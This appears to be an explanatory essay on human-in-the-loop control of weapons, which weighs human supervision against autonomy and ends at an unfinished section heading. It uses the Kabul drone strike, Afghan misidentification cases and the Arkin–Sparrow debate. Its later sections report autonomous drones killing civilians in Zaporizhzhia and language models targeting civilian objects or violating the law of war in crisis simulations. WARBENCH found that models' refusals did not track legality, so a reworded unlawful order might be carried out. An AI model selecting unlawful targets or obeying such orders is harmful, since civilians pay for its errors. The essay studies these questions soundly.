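# Human-in-the-loop control of weapon systems: effects on targeting quality and soldier stress

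## What a human in the loop does in a weapon system

In human-in-the-loop control, a weapon attacks only after a person has approved that attack. Armed forces now use machines for part of the work of finding, selecting and striking targets, and many governments present the human in the loop as a safeguard. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials often cite a US requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. The term is also imprecise, because an attack involves a chain of decisions and a person can step in at several points along it.

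### One attack, from detection to damage assessment

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. By the military's account, people picked out the car, watched it and decided to hit it. The strike therefore shows what human control involves when people make nearly all the decisions.

Armed forces describe targeting in slightly different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice, the phases overlap and loop back, and the decision to use force can originate in any of the first three.

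On 26 August 2021, while US forces were evacuating people through Kabul airport, the Afghan branch of Islamic State (ISIS-K) attacked one of its gates and killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later, US forces were trying to stop the next attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, who gave the official timeline for U.S. Central Command (2021), described the US strike that day as self-defence, which the rules allowed on "reasonable certainty" of an imminent threat. He expected later strikes in Afghanistan to face a higher standard. So people had settled how much proof a strike would need, and roughly how long there would be to gather it, before anyone saw the car.

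Identifying the target took eight hours. In the day and a half before the strike, the team directing it (the "strike cell") and commanders at the airport received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats. Some of these conflicted, but a white Corolla came up repeatedly. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla pulled into a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K and that as many as six Reaper drones were watching. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and one of the car's stops was the office of Ahmadi's employer. But what the men in the car did seemed to fit the intelligence. They collected a bag, and late in the morning they unloaded more bags and some jugs, about when a report came in that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon several men loaded the trunk with what the watchers took to be explosives.

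At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a compound about three kilometres from the airport. The strike cell then had to judge the expected harm to civilians. It saw one man in the car and one beside it, and believed the area was otherwise clear. To limit harm, it chose to strike while the car stood still, with a single missile set to explode inside the vehicle. These precautions were sensible but based on a wrong count of the people there. The cell's commander had the authority to fire, and the missile hit at 4:53.

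Video from two minutes before launch offered one more chance to call off the strike. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, the Air Force inspector general, Sami Said, describes evidence in the footage of a child at the compound. He found it by studying the footage carefully, away from the pressure of the moment. The teams operating the drones could pass context to the strike cell only through a secure chat.

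The last stage is review. Analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and at least three dead children within three hours, according to New York Times reporting cited in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*. Central Command acknowledged possible civilian casualties after about six hours, but its leaders kept defending the attack, and McKenzie did not call it a mistake until 17 September.

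Said's inquiry, summarized in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. McKenzie insisted that the cell had not rushed, but Said concluded that eight hours was too compressed for the kind of analysis that catches a misidentification, as Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* recounts. Both are probably right, since the cell was deliberate but spent most of its deliberation building on a wrong first guess. People were involved at every point where they could have been, and none of them stopped the error. One strike can't show how often this happens, though, and McKenzie pointed to another drone strike two days earlier that had hit its intended target.

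### In, on and out of the loop

Kabul had a *human in the loop*, because no missile would have flown without a commander's approval. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself unless a person watching it intervenes in time. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop an individual attack once someone has activated the weapon. Saxton (2026) draws the same distinction in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* and complains that people use "human in the loop" for all three arrangements.

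These terms describe where the person is, and usage is less settled for the terms that describe the machine. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means. The US Department of Defense's directive on the subject, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does define its terms precisely, based on who selects the target.

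A *semi-autonomous weapon* attacks only targets that a person has selected. It may do many other tasks by itself, such as spotting and ranking possible targets, timing the shot and homing in on the target. For example, the American Patriot air-defence system in its manual mode detects and tracks an incoming object, and an operator decides whether to engage it.

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that has defended ships against missiles since 1980, works this way in its automatic mode. It searches for targets, detects and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them. A weapon is still autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it.

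A *decision-support system* is software that identifies or recommends targets and leaves a person to decide whether to attack. It need not be connected to a weapon. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile-phone location data to alert operators when a person already marked as a target arrives at a given place. Several armies now run whole campaigns with the help of such software.

The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on how it is used. Patriot also has an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages the selected target without the operator, so changing the mode turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from this that the category often depends more on the configuration and the rules of engagement than on the hardware. Brimstone, a British missile, is also hard to classify. Crews can fire a salvo into a defined area,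 where the missiles select their own targets. Under the US definitions, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a whole class, such as a model of tank, does not count as one. The salvo would therefore be semi-autonomous if the crew was targeting a known column and autonomous if it was firing at any tanks in the area.

Short reaction times also blur the line between "on" and "out of" the loop. A sea-skimming missile leaves a ship's crew two or three seconds to respond. An operator can switch Phalanx on and off and suspend its fire, which puts that person on the loop, but has almost no real control over any single shot. With a landmine, humans are fully out of the loop, because nobody supervises it once it is armed. Saxton describes a newer, similar case, in which software from a company called Occam lets Ukrainian drones wait in cover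 inside a set area and strike what advances. Because the drones receive no signal, an enemy cannot jam them, and presumably nobody can call them back.

### Three legal duties

Whether a person or a machine selects the target, the people who plan and order an attack have three duties under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

*Distinction* means that the parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A civilian loses this protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting.

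*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. It allows some civilian harm.

*Precaution* requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose means and timing that spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not lawful or that the harm would be excessive.

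All three call for judgement about a particular place at a particular moment. In Kabul the cell could make those judgements about one car in one courtyard, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make them earlier and for many possible strikes. Such a weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches a stored "target profile", such as the shape, heat or speed of a type of vehicle, so the user does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore argues in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. Today most users keep that task manageable by using such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. The ICRC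 brought proposals for binding limits to the final session of the UN expert group on these weapons, which opened on 31 August 2026.

The law judges commanders on what they could reasonably have known at the time, so an attack can go terribly wrong without being illegal. Said found no violation of the law of war in the Kabul strike.

### Two ways to get a target wrong

*Targeting quality* is how often attacks hit lawful targets, spare everyone and everything else, and keep incidental harm in proportion. Two opposite errors reduce it. A *wrongful attack* hits a person or object that the attacker mistook for a lawful target, whether or not the attack broke the law. A *missed target* is a lawful target that the attacker wrongly left alone. The attack that killed Ahmadi was wrongful in this sense. If people watching through a drone's camera had seen the bomber of 26 August that morning but held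 fire for lack of proof, the bomber would have been a missed target, and well over a hundred civilians would still have died.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose analysts could combine everything they know about a car into a single score for how likely it is to carry a bomb. Cars with bombs would mostly score higher than cars without, but the two groups would overlap, since a careful bomber drives like a commuter and a commuter may have jugs in the trunk. Someone has to choose the score at which to attack. With a higher threshold, fewer commuters die but more bombs reach the gate, and a lower threshold has the opposite effect. As long as the groups overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors. A force could avoid every wrongful attack by never firing, but the US Department of Defense states in its directive that minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest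 possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

Better information can prevent mistaken strikes without letting more real attacks through, because it makes civilians easier to distinguish from threats. A stricter standard of proof might have saved the family in Kabul, but applied to all the other threats that week, it might also have let a real attack through. Having a second person review the last two minutes of video would have carried much less of that risk. The value of adding a person to a targeting process therefore depends a lot on whether that person will know something the machine does not, or will only add another approval that a strike needs.

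### Trusting the machine too much or too little

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it. A decision-support system that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person believes its output and acts on it, so the protection of civilians depends on how well that person can judge when to doubt the system.

*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, so relying heavily on a machine that is nearly always right is not in itself a bias. Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, the person acts on output that is wrong. For example, the software marks an aid worker's car as a bomber's, and the operator approves the strike despite signs to the contrary. In an *error of omission*, the person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example,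 the operator doesn't check a courtyard for civilians because the screen shows none, or lets the real bomber's car go by because the software didn't flag it. Errors of omission can therefore lead to wrongful attacks as well as missed targets.

*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's output even though it is reliable enough to use. An operator who has seen the software make one mistake may overrule it the next ten times, when it is right. The operator may then miss a target that the software correctly identified, or kill a child in a courtyard after it correctly warned that the child was there.

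In the Kabul case, the analysts trusted their own first reading too much, which is a different fault from these two. People also make mistakes when they have no machine to defer to, and any fair test of human supervision has to count those mistakes too.

### The two claims under test

Most of the argument about human control concerns two claims. The first is that supervision improves targeting because a person who approves or can stop a weapon's attacks will prevent more wrongful attacks than they cause, without letting too many lawful targets go. People who want a human to decide on each attack usually rely on this claim, though some would want that even if it made targeting no better.

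The second claim comes mostly from people who favour more automation. They argue that machines can lower soldiers' stress by taking them out of danger and relieving them of some of the work of killing, and that less stressed soldiers behave better. Both steps must hold for the argument to work. Automation might replace fear with some other strain, or stress might not be the main reason soldiers harm people they should not. The strike cell that killed the Ahmadi family was working from Qatar, far from any bomb at the airport gates, but under what McKenzie called "extreme time pressure".

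## The case for a human decision on each attack

Supporters of human control over weapons reach that position by different routes. The ICRC starts from the law of war. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 civil society organizations that Human Rights Watch helped to found, adds moral objections. Noel Sharkey, who has chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, draws on the psychology of people who supervise machines. Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, draws on a mistake of his own. Put together, their arguments make a case for a human decision on each attack, which runs roughly like this:

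1. Lawful targeting requires someone to judge context and intent.
2. Machines fail unpredictably in conditions unlike those of their training.
3. A person can doubt, wait or show mercy.
4. Therefore a person should decide on each attack.

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. A person would then have to choose every human target, but a ship's gun could still shoot down missiles without a human decision on each attack.

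Governments have not agreed to ban targeting people or to limit targets to inherently military objects such as tanks and warships. The draft before the UN expert group in August lacked both rules, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to add them. On 21 November, governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

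### Judging context and intent

Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on their intent. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. The thief keeps legal protection from attack if the motive is personal gain but loses it for as long as the theft lasts if the weapons are for the enemy, even though a camera might record the same thing in both cases.

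Surrender is just as hard to reduce to a pattern. The law prescribes no single sign for it, and governments disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle can move much like one about to raise it. Wounded soldiers, whom the law also protects, may lie still, wave incoherently or move towards the enemy for help. The user of an autonomous weapon has to allow for all these cases in advance, and the ICRC doubts that any target profile could cover them.

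The difficulty is smaller where few people could be mistaken for targets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons, but in *Robots and respect* (2016) he accepts that confining them to narrow settings may make lawful targets much easier to distinguish. Ramos allows that they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The need to judge intent is therefore a much stronger argument for a human decision in a town than in a submarine hunt.

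A more awkward objection is that people misread context too. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), a US research organization that studies military operations. In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers at an observation post saw a group digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Enemy fighters had attacked the soldiers every day for the past week, and had previously attacked from a position near the ridge. The soldiers took the group for men because nobody wore a headscarf, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. Their commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four. The girls had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. Context misled the soldiers because a week of attacks made farm work look like preparation for another.

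Supporters of human judgement can reply that such cases show how hard the task is, and that a machine would not necessarily do it better. CNA's figure is also a share of casualties rather than an error rate, so it leaves out every time a soldier checked again and rightly held fire. CNA recommends comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target, which would provide much stronger evidence than examples from either side.

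### Failing unpredictably

With some machine-learning systems, nobody can fully explain or predict what output a given input will produce. The ICRC calls the use of a weapon that relies on such a system "tantamount to blind firing". War makes prediction harder, since an enemy will try to jam, hack or deceive the sensors, and peacetime tests can't anticipate every trick. Drones in a swarm also react to one another, which may produce behaviour that no commander could foresee.

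A recent case is ambiguous. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) recounts how Russian drones that their operators could no longer control attacked Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Their software had learned to target fuel canisters, some of which stood near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing all of them. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

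The fatal error was in navigation, though, and missiles that people aim also go off course. The case is more informative about the choice of target. A fuel canister is a military objective only in some circumstances, and Moffett thinks that treating all of them as targets was probably a war crime. People made that choice before launch, and nobody could call the drones off afterwards.

One objection is that human error is also hard to predict, so armed forces should test the machines and limit their use rather than require approval for each shot. CNA suggests using them first where civilians are rare or easy to identify, then in harder settings as evidence accumulates. That seems reasonable for errors that tests can reveal. But a software flaw can recur in every copy of a weapon, while one tired officer's misjudgement affects one unit. A human approver can limit the damage from such a flaw,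 provided they have information other than the faulty output.

### Doubt, delay and mercy

Stop Killer Robots argues that machines lack the compassion and the understanding of human dignity that ethical choices in war require. An attack in Uruzgan province in February 2010 shows how these qualities can stop an attack, though sometimes only after firing has begun. US helicopters were firing on three vehicles that a US ground team believed were a threat. The pilots saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes, which in Afghanistan usually meant women. They stopped firing and radioed that they might have hit civilians.

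The attack had caused 23 civilian casualties by the time people had doubts and stopped it. CNA reports that a drone crew had watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours and that analysts had told the crew children were present, but the ground team never learned of it. Passing on that warning might have prevented the attack.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favours autonomous weapons, answers that machines would be free of the fear and anger that lead soldiers to do wrong. But mercy can also mean sparing an enemy whom the law allows a soldier to shoot, such as one who is half asleep and has not surrendered. Some soldiers hold their fire in that situation, but a machine that followed the law perfectly would still shoot. On a strict measure of targeting quality, the spared enemy might be a missed target, so this part of the case for human control doesn't depend on accuracy.

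### What happened to Ramos's platoon

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) recounts a firefight in August 2009 in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. Ramos's platoon of Rangers had been fighting for twenty hours, had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and had taken several casualties. Smoke from burning ammunition was drifting along the ridge, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, a machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

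The incident counts against human judgement, because an officer with trained observers, air support and a radio made the wrong decision. Such errors were not rare. By CNA's count, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties in the major combat of 2003 in Iraq. Three reports agreed, but the snipers and gunners may well have known that the enemy was supposed to be near. If so, their sightings were weaker confirmation than they seemed.

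Ramos thinks that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. That supports giving an officer better information. An autonomous weapon might have held fire because it had the Rangers' positions, or it might have fired at the same movement. Ramos bases his case against such weapons on a different example, a child crouching by a city street who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that a machine can only compute probabilities there, while a soldier can judge. The night and day on the ridge show that soldiers judge badly too, at least when they are exhausted and every report agrees.

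### Sharkey's five levels of supervision

If people are this fallible, it matters how a system uses them. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ranks five arrangements, from most to least human control:

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
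| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Levels 1 to 3 all put a human in the loop, so Sharkey is asking for more than officials usually promise. He rejects mere approval because experiments have linked it to automation bias.

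He has two reasons for rejecting the short veto at level 4. The weapon will attack unless someone objects, whereas the law tells attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian. An operator who is distracted or unsure therefore lets the attack go ahead. The other reason is time. Careful reasoning needs attention and memory, and under pressure people fall back on fast, automatic thinking, in which Sharkey finds four faults:

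- It suppresses doubt, so an ambiguous figure becomes a definite enemy.
- It invents intentions. People loading muckrakes onto a truck become people loading rifles.
- It favours whatever someone, or some computer, has just suggested.
- It ignores missing evidence. A man firing a rifle looks hostile until someone notices the wolf that is after his goats.

Sharkey's example is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war and killed three airmen.

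Supporters of automation can also use the argument about time. If people reason badly in a few seconds, perhaps machines should do more of the work in those seconds, as *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* suggests. Sharkey would presumably answer that a force with no time to think should not attack. That is a good answer when the target is a suspicious car, but not when a missile is about to hit a ship. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) address this problem by keeping a version of Sharkey's scale but letting the required level of human control depend on the mission, the place and how the weapon works.

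Having more time to decide also helps less than Sharkey's argument implies. The strike cell in Kabul had eight hours and the drone crew in Uruzgan had more than three, yet both groups wrongly inferred hostile intentions. Sharkey also sets other conditions, including "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". Neither group had that, but few attackers do, and a rule that literally required it would forbid most attacks that people now carry out by hand.

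CNA doubts that the final approval is the best place for human judgement. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan put more effort into learning what normal civilian life looked like and planning alternatives to heavy weapons. The civilian casualties it caused fell over time, with no apparent harm to its missions. CNA attributes this largely to soldiers having fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment. Several things changed at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed, and there is no reason in this record to drop the final check when doing the earlier work.

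### Someone to answer for the attack

Even if machines made fewer mistakes than people, two arguments for human control would remain, because a human can be held accountable for an attack and can act as a moral agent. Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish these two roles from the human's role as a safeguard against failure. Amanda Sharkey (2018) likewise separates objections of principle, such as those based on dignity, from doubts about what the technology can do.

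Stop Killer Robots warns of an "accountability gap" when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. A machine can't stand trial, and the commander may truthfully say that nobody could have foreseen the strike. Ramos couldn't truthfully make that claim and didn't try to.

Opponents of requiring human approval for each attack usually argue that a person always activates the weapon and can answer for doing so. The ICRC agrees that humans remain accountable under the law, which is why it wants them to be able to foresee the weapon's effects. Approval of each attack would make it easier to establish who knew what, but it wouldn't guarantee punishment, since a war crime requires intent or serious negligence. It would also be unfair to blame an operator who had two seconds to decide and no independent information, and doing so wouldn't give humans any control over the weapon.

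### Killing by machine and dignity

The dignity argument is about what it means to be killed by an autonomous weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* objects to reducing people to data and then using the data to harm them. Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, makes a related argument that the rules of war rest partly on respect for the enemy's humanity, and that an attacker who leaves the killing to a robot fails to show that respect. The dignity argument would protect soldiers as well as civilians, and it fits the ICRC's wish to treat weapons that target people more strictly than weapons that target missiles.

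Critics can point out that an artillery shell shows no respect either. Sparrow concedes that his argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention, much as custom determines which treatment of a corpse is an insult. He thinks convention is still enough to justify a ban. The ICRC's position is in tension here, because it warns against "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines" while insisting that, as a matter of law, a human always makes the decision to attack.

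If the machine really is more accurate, requiring a human decision out of respect for the people in the target area would lead to more of them being killed. Human approval may also show them little respect, since an operator who approves names from a list after a glance at each score has also reduced people to data.

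## The case that machines without fear or anger would do less harm

Ronald Arkin, who directed a robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech, argues that autonomous weapons could eventually spare more civilians than soldiers do. He expects the machines to be imperfect, and *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) compares them with how soldiers actually behave. Arkin thinks this is a low standard, and his evidence includes a 2006 survey in which about a tenth of US troops in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians. If he is right, requiring a human decision for each attack will at some point lead to more civilian deaths.

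### Arkin's six reasons

Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who waits to see whether a figure is armed may die waiting, and so has a motive to shoot early. A commander can send a robot closer, let it draw fire and accept its loss. On the ridge in Kunar, a robot could have gone to look and found girls cutting grass. But sending a robot removes only the danger to the shooter. The strike cell that ordered the Kabul strike was safe in Qatar, and it fired because it feared for people at the airport. A robot guarding the airport would have faced the same choice between waiting and firing.

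Arkin also expects robots to carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that works through walls and instruments that detect vibrations in the ground. He expects software to combine reports from many sources far faster than a person could. In Uruzgan, such software might have passed the warning about children to the ground team.

Engineers can design a robot without the anger and fear that cloud a soldier's judgement. A robot also need not share "scenario fulfilment", a form of confirmation bias that affects people under stress. Arkin cites this as a likely factor in the USS Vincennes' shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. But software could still start from a bad tip, and a program set to look for a white Corolla in Kabul would also have found Ahmadi's.

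Finally, a robot working in a team with soldiers could record what everyone did and report abuses. Soldiers who knew this might behave better.

A force could get several of these benefits while people still approved every attack. Better sensors and faster software would also help a human decision-maker, and an unarmed robot could do the monitoring. Arkin (2015) himself welcomes software that would advise soldiers on ethics. The case for removing the human decision-maker therefore rests mainly on the claims about self-preservation, emotion and biased thinking.

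### From soldiers' faults to fewer civilian deaths

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Soldiers under the stress of combat often break the law of war.
2. Engineers can build machines that lack the causes of those breaches, such as fear, anger and the wish for revenge.
3. Engineers can also make machines identify lawful targets at least as well as soldiers do.
4. Such machines would therefore harm fewer civilians than soldiers on the same missions.

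Arkin adds that if this is achievable, there may be a moral duty to use the machines. He compares it to Human Rights Watch's view that there is a duty to use precision-guided weapons in cities.

Sparrow argues that governments will go to war more readily when they risk none of their own troops, so machines that do less harm on the same missions could still cause more deaths overall. The same argument applies to remotely piloted drones. Arkin lists a lower threshold for war among the objections he has to meet, and better targeting cannot resolve it.

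Stress also explains only some of what goes wrong. Arkin's own list of likely causes of war crimes includes revenge and frustration but also poor training, unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure for a high body count. A machine without emotions wouldn't remove all of these causes. For example, a commander under pressure for a high body count could lower the machine's threshold for attack.

Civilians also die in attacks that investigators find lawful, as in Kabul. In Kunar, fear may well have made the soldiers' mistaken identification more likely, but a fearless machine that made the same mistake would also have killed the girl. The argument therefore depends heavily on its third premise.

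### How far Arkin goes

Arkin has always described this achievement as being in the future. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he calls better-than-human conduct "ultimately attainable" but "not soon and not easily". By then, his laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation. In 2010 he had listed unsolved problems including turning the law into rules a machine can apply, telling combatants from civilians, and making clear who is responsible for what the machine does. In a chapter for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), he put battlefield use of such ethical software "a decade or two away".

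In 2015 he also proposed using the weapons only on specialized missions, such as countering snipers or guarding a perimeter, and in intense wars between states rather than against insurgents. The weapons would fight alongside soldiers, who could override them.

These limits are sensible, but the survey he relies on covers troops fighting insurgents in Iraq, the kind of war from which he would exclude the machines. One of the missions he would permit is clearing rooms, which can hold families as well as gunmen.

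In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020), Arkin supports a moratorium until the weapons are shown to be safe and effective, and would ban them if they can't reduce civilian harm. He also wants soldiers to remain on the battlefield. Others now use parts of his argument without first requiring evidence of safety and effectiveness. In *Killer robots are on the horizon* (2026), Duncan reports that a US official told UN talks that human judgement in war is "often flawed, even when legally compliant", and warned against any standard that would hamper innovation. A co-founder of Foundation, which makes armed humanlike robots, sees "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026).

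### Can a machine tell who is a lawful target?

Sparrow thinks Arkin greatly underestimates this problem. A weapon targeting armed men has to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, in poor light, from any angle, while its own camera is moving. It must also detect and count the unarmed people nearby to judge whether the expected harm is excessive. Even perfect recognition of objects wouldn't be enough. In many places men carry guns as a matter of honour, and an old tank may be in a playground for children to climb on. A warship whose guns are destroyed may look the same on radar as one that can fight.

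Arkin's main answer is software he calls an "ethical governor", which checks each proposed attack before the weapon can fire. It blocks any attack that would violate a set of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Even when no prohibition applies, the weapon may fire only if a human commander has obligated it to attack.

This could stop a machine from attacking civilians, but only if another part of the system recognizes them as civilians. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that the robot classifies situations correctly. If the software had labelled the girls in Kunar as fighters, no rule in the governor would have prohibited shooting them. The rules are also a difficulty. Arkin concedes in his UN chapter that they are abstract, open to interpretation and often in conflict with one another.

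He also suggests letting a person monitor the machine's reasoning and step in. Sparrow replies that a machine that can't make ethical judgements reliably can't be trusted to recognize when it needs human help. That goes too far for perception, because a program can report low confidence that an object is a rifle even if it can't determine whether it is one. The reply is stronger for errors made with high confidence, because the machine wouldn't request help with those.

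Sparrow also objects to judging machines by whether they do better than humans. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants isn't excused because others kill three. Sparrow suggests that the right standard may be perfection, and that "better than humans" is good enough only if the number of dead is all that matters. But commanders have to choose between imperfect means, and under the duty of precaution they should prefer the one that spares more civilians. If a machine did spare more, its remaining errors would be a weak reason to send soldiers who made more.

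Sparrow accepts machines in narrow settings, such as attacks on ships or tanks in a limited area, and thinks they might even be more reliable than people there. He doubts their use against infantry and insurgents in towns, and Arkin doesn't propose using them against insurgents there either. The two disagree less about today's weapons than their conclusions suggest.

### Orders that a soldier would refuse

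Horror or shame can lead a soldier to refuse an order to shoot prisoners. A machine without fear or anger also lacks these emotions, and it will carry out the order unless someone has built in a way to refuse.

In theory, Arkin's governor deals with this, because a commander's order can't override a prohibition. But he admits that armed forces may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse orders. Whoever controls the software could also change the prohibitions. An officer planning a massacre has to find enough soldiers willing to take part, and any of them might refuse or tell others. With machines, one software change could remove the prohibition from every unit at once.

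Supporters of Arkin can answer that soldiers often obey orders to kill civilians, and that a machine could record who gave them. The record would help only if the people who held it wanted the crime punished. Arkin's list of reasons for killing civilians includes terrorizing a population into compliance and wiping out an ethnic group. He is right that such thinking is alien to machines, but a machine can carry out a commander's plan without sharing the motive.

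The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia felt no anger, but this protected nobody because people had chosen the targets before launch. Because of this human targeting, Sparrow doubts in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that the drone that killed three people there was fully autonomous.

### Why not keep a person at a distance?

Remote control already removes the need for self-preservation. The crew of a Reaper drone can lose the aircraft without being hurt, so they can risk waiting, and a person still decides whether to fire. Arkin's first reason therefore supports uncrewed weapons in general, but doesn't favor autonomous weapons over remotely piloted ones.

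Arkin replies that abuses of drones occur "even when a human operator is directly in charge". He cites news reports from 2010 that blamed a drone crew for Afghan civilian deaths, apparently those in Uruzgan. He also warns that distance can lead to "numbed killing", in which operators lose the sense that their targets are people.

The Uruzgan case shows that putting the operator out of danger isn't enough to prevent targeting errors. But it also weakens Arkin's argument, because the crew had no reason to fear for its own life when it misidentified the vehicles. Scenario fulfilment is a plausible cause of the error. A machine might avoid it, but so might a second crew that hadn't heard the first crew's theory.

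A better argument against remote control is that it needs a radio link. Sparrow points out that an enemy can jam the link or attack the satellites that carry it, and that a submarine has to stay silent to survive. Some Ukrainian drones already keep chasing a target that a person has selected when jamming makes remote control impossible. The weakness of radio links explains why armed forces want autonomy, but it doesn't show that autonomy spares civilians. A drone that loses its link could instead break off the attack, though it would then miss more targets.

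### What newer AI changes

In 2016, Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer judging proportionality without human-level general intelligence. Language models can now read a description of an attack, apply the law of war to it and explain their answer. This makes it much harder to argue that machines can't do this kind of reasoning at all, and it is progress on one of the problems Arkin listed in 2010.

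The reliability of these machines is still a problem. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 prompts based on US military doctrine and found systematic failures. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Perception was also imperfect. The best model in *BEDI* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 79% on a test of determining targets in drone images. Much stronger models have come out since these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. According to Duncan, though, Anthropic said this spring that its model Claude was not yet reliable enough for life-and-death decisions.

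A model's refusals cannot replace legal judgement. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and found no relationship between how often a model refused and how well it complied with the law. No model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence there was as severe as elsewhere. A model that refuses some orders may therefore be reacting to the setting or the wording, and might carry out an unlawful order phrased differently.

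None of this settles Arkin's claim, which compares machines with soldiers. A model that misjudges one scenario in five might still do better than an exhausted platoon, and testing that would require giving soldiers the same scenarios. Written scenarios also supply facts that a weapon has to detect. If a scenario states that some girls are cutting grass with sickles, a model would presumably recognize them as civilians, but the difficulty on the ridge in Kunar was finding out who they were and what they were doing.

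Weapons also can't always use the best models, because a weapon that must keep working when an enemy jams its link has to carry its software on board, where computing power is limited. In *WARBENCH*, the most advanced models sometimes misjudged proportionality when weighing several objectives, but the small models designed for such limited hardware committed fundamental violations of the law.

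## The view that supervision works only under certain conditions

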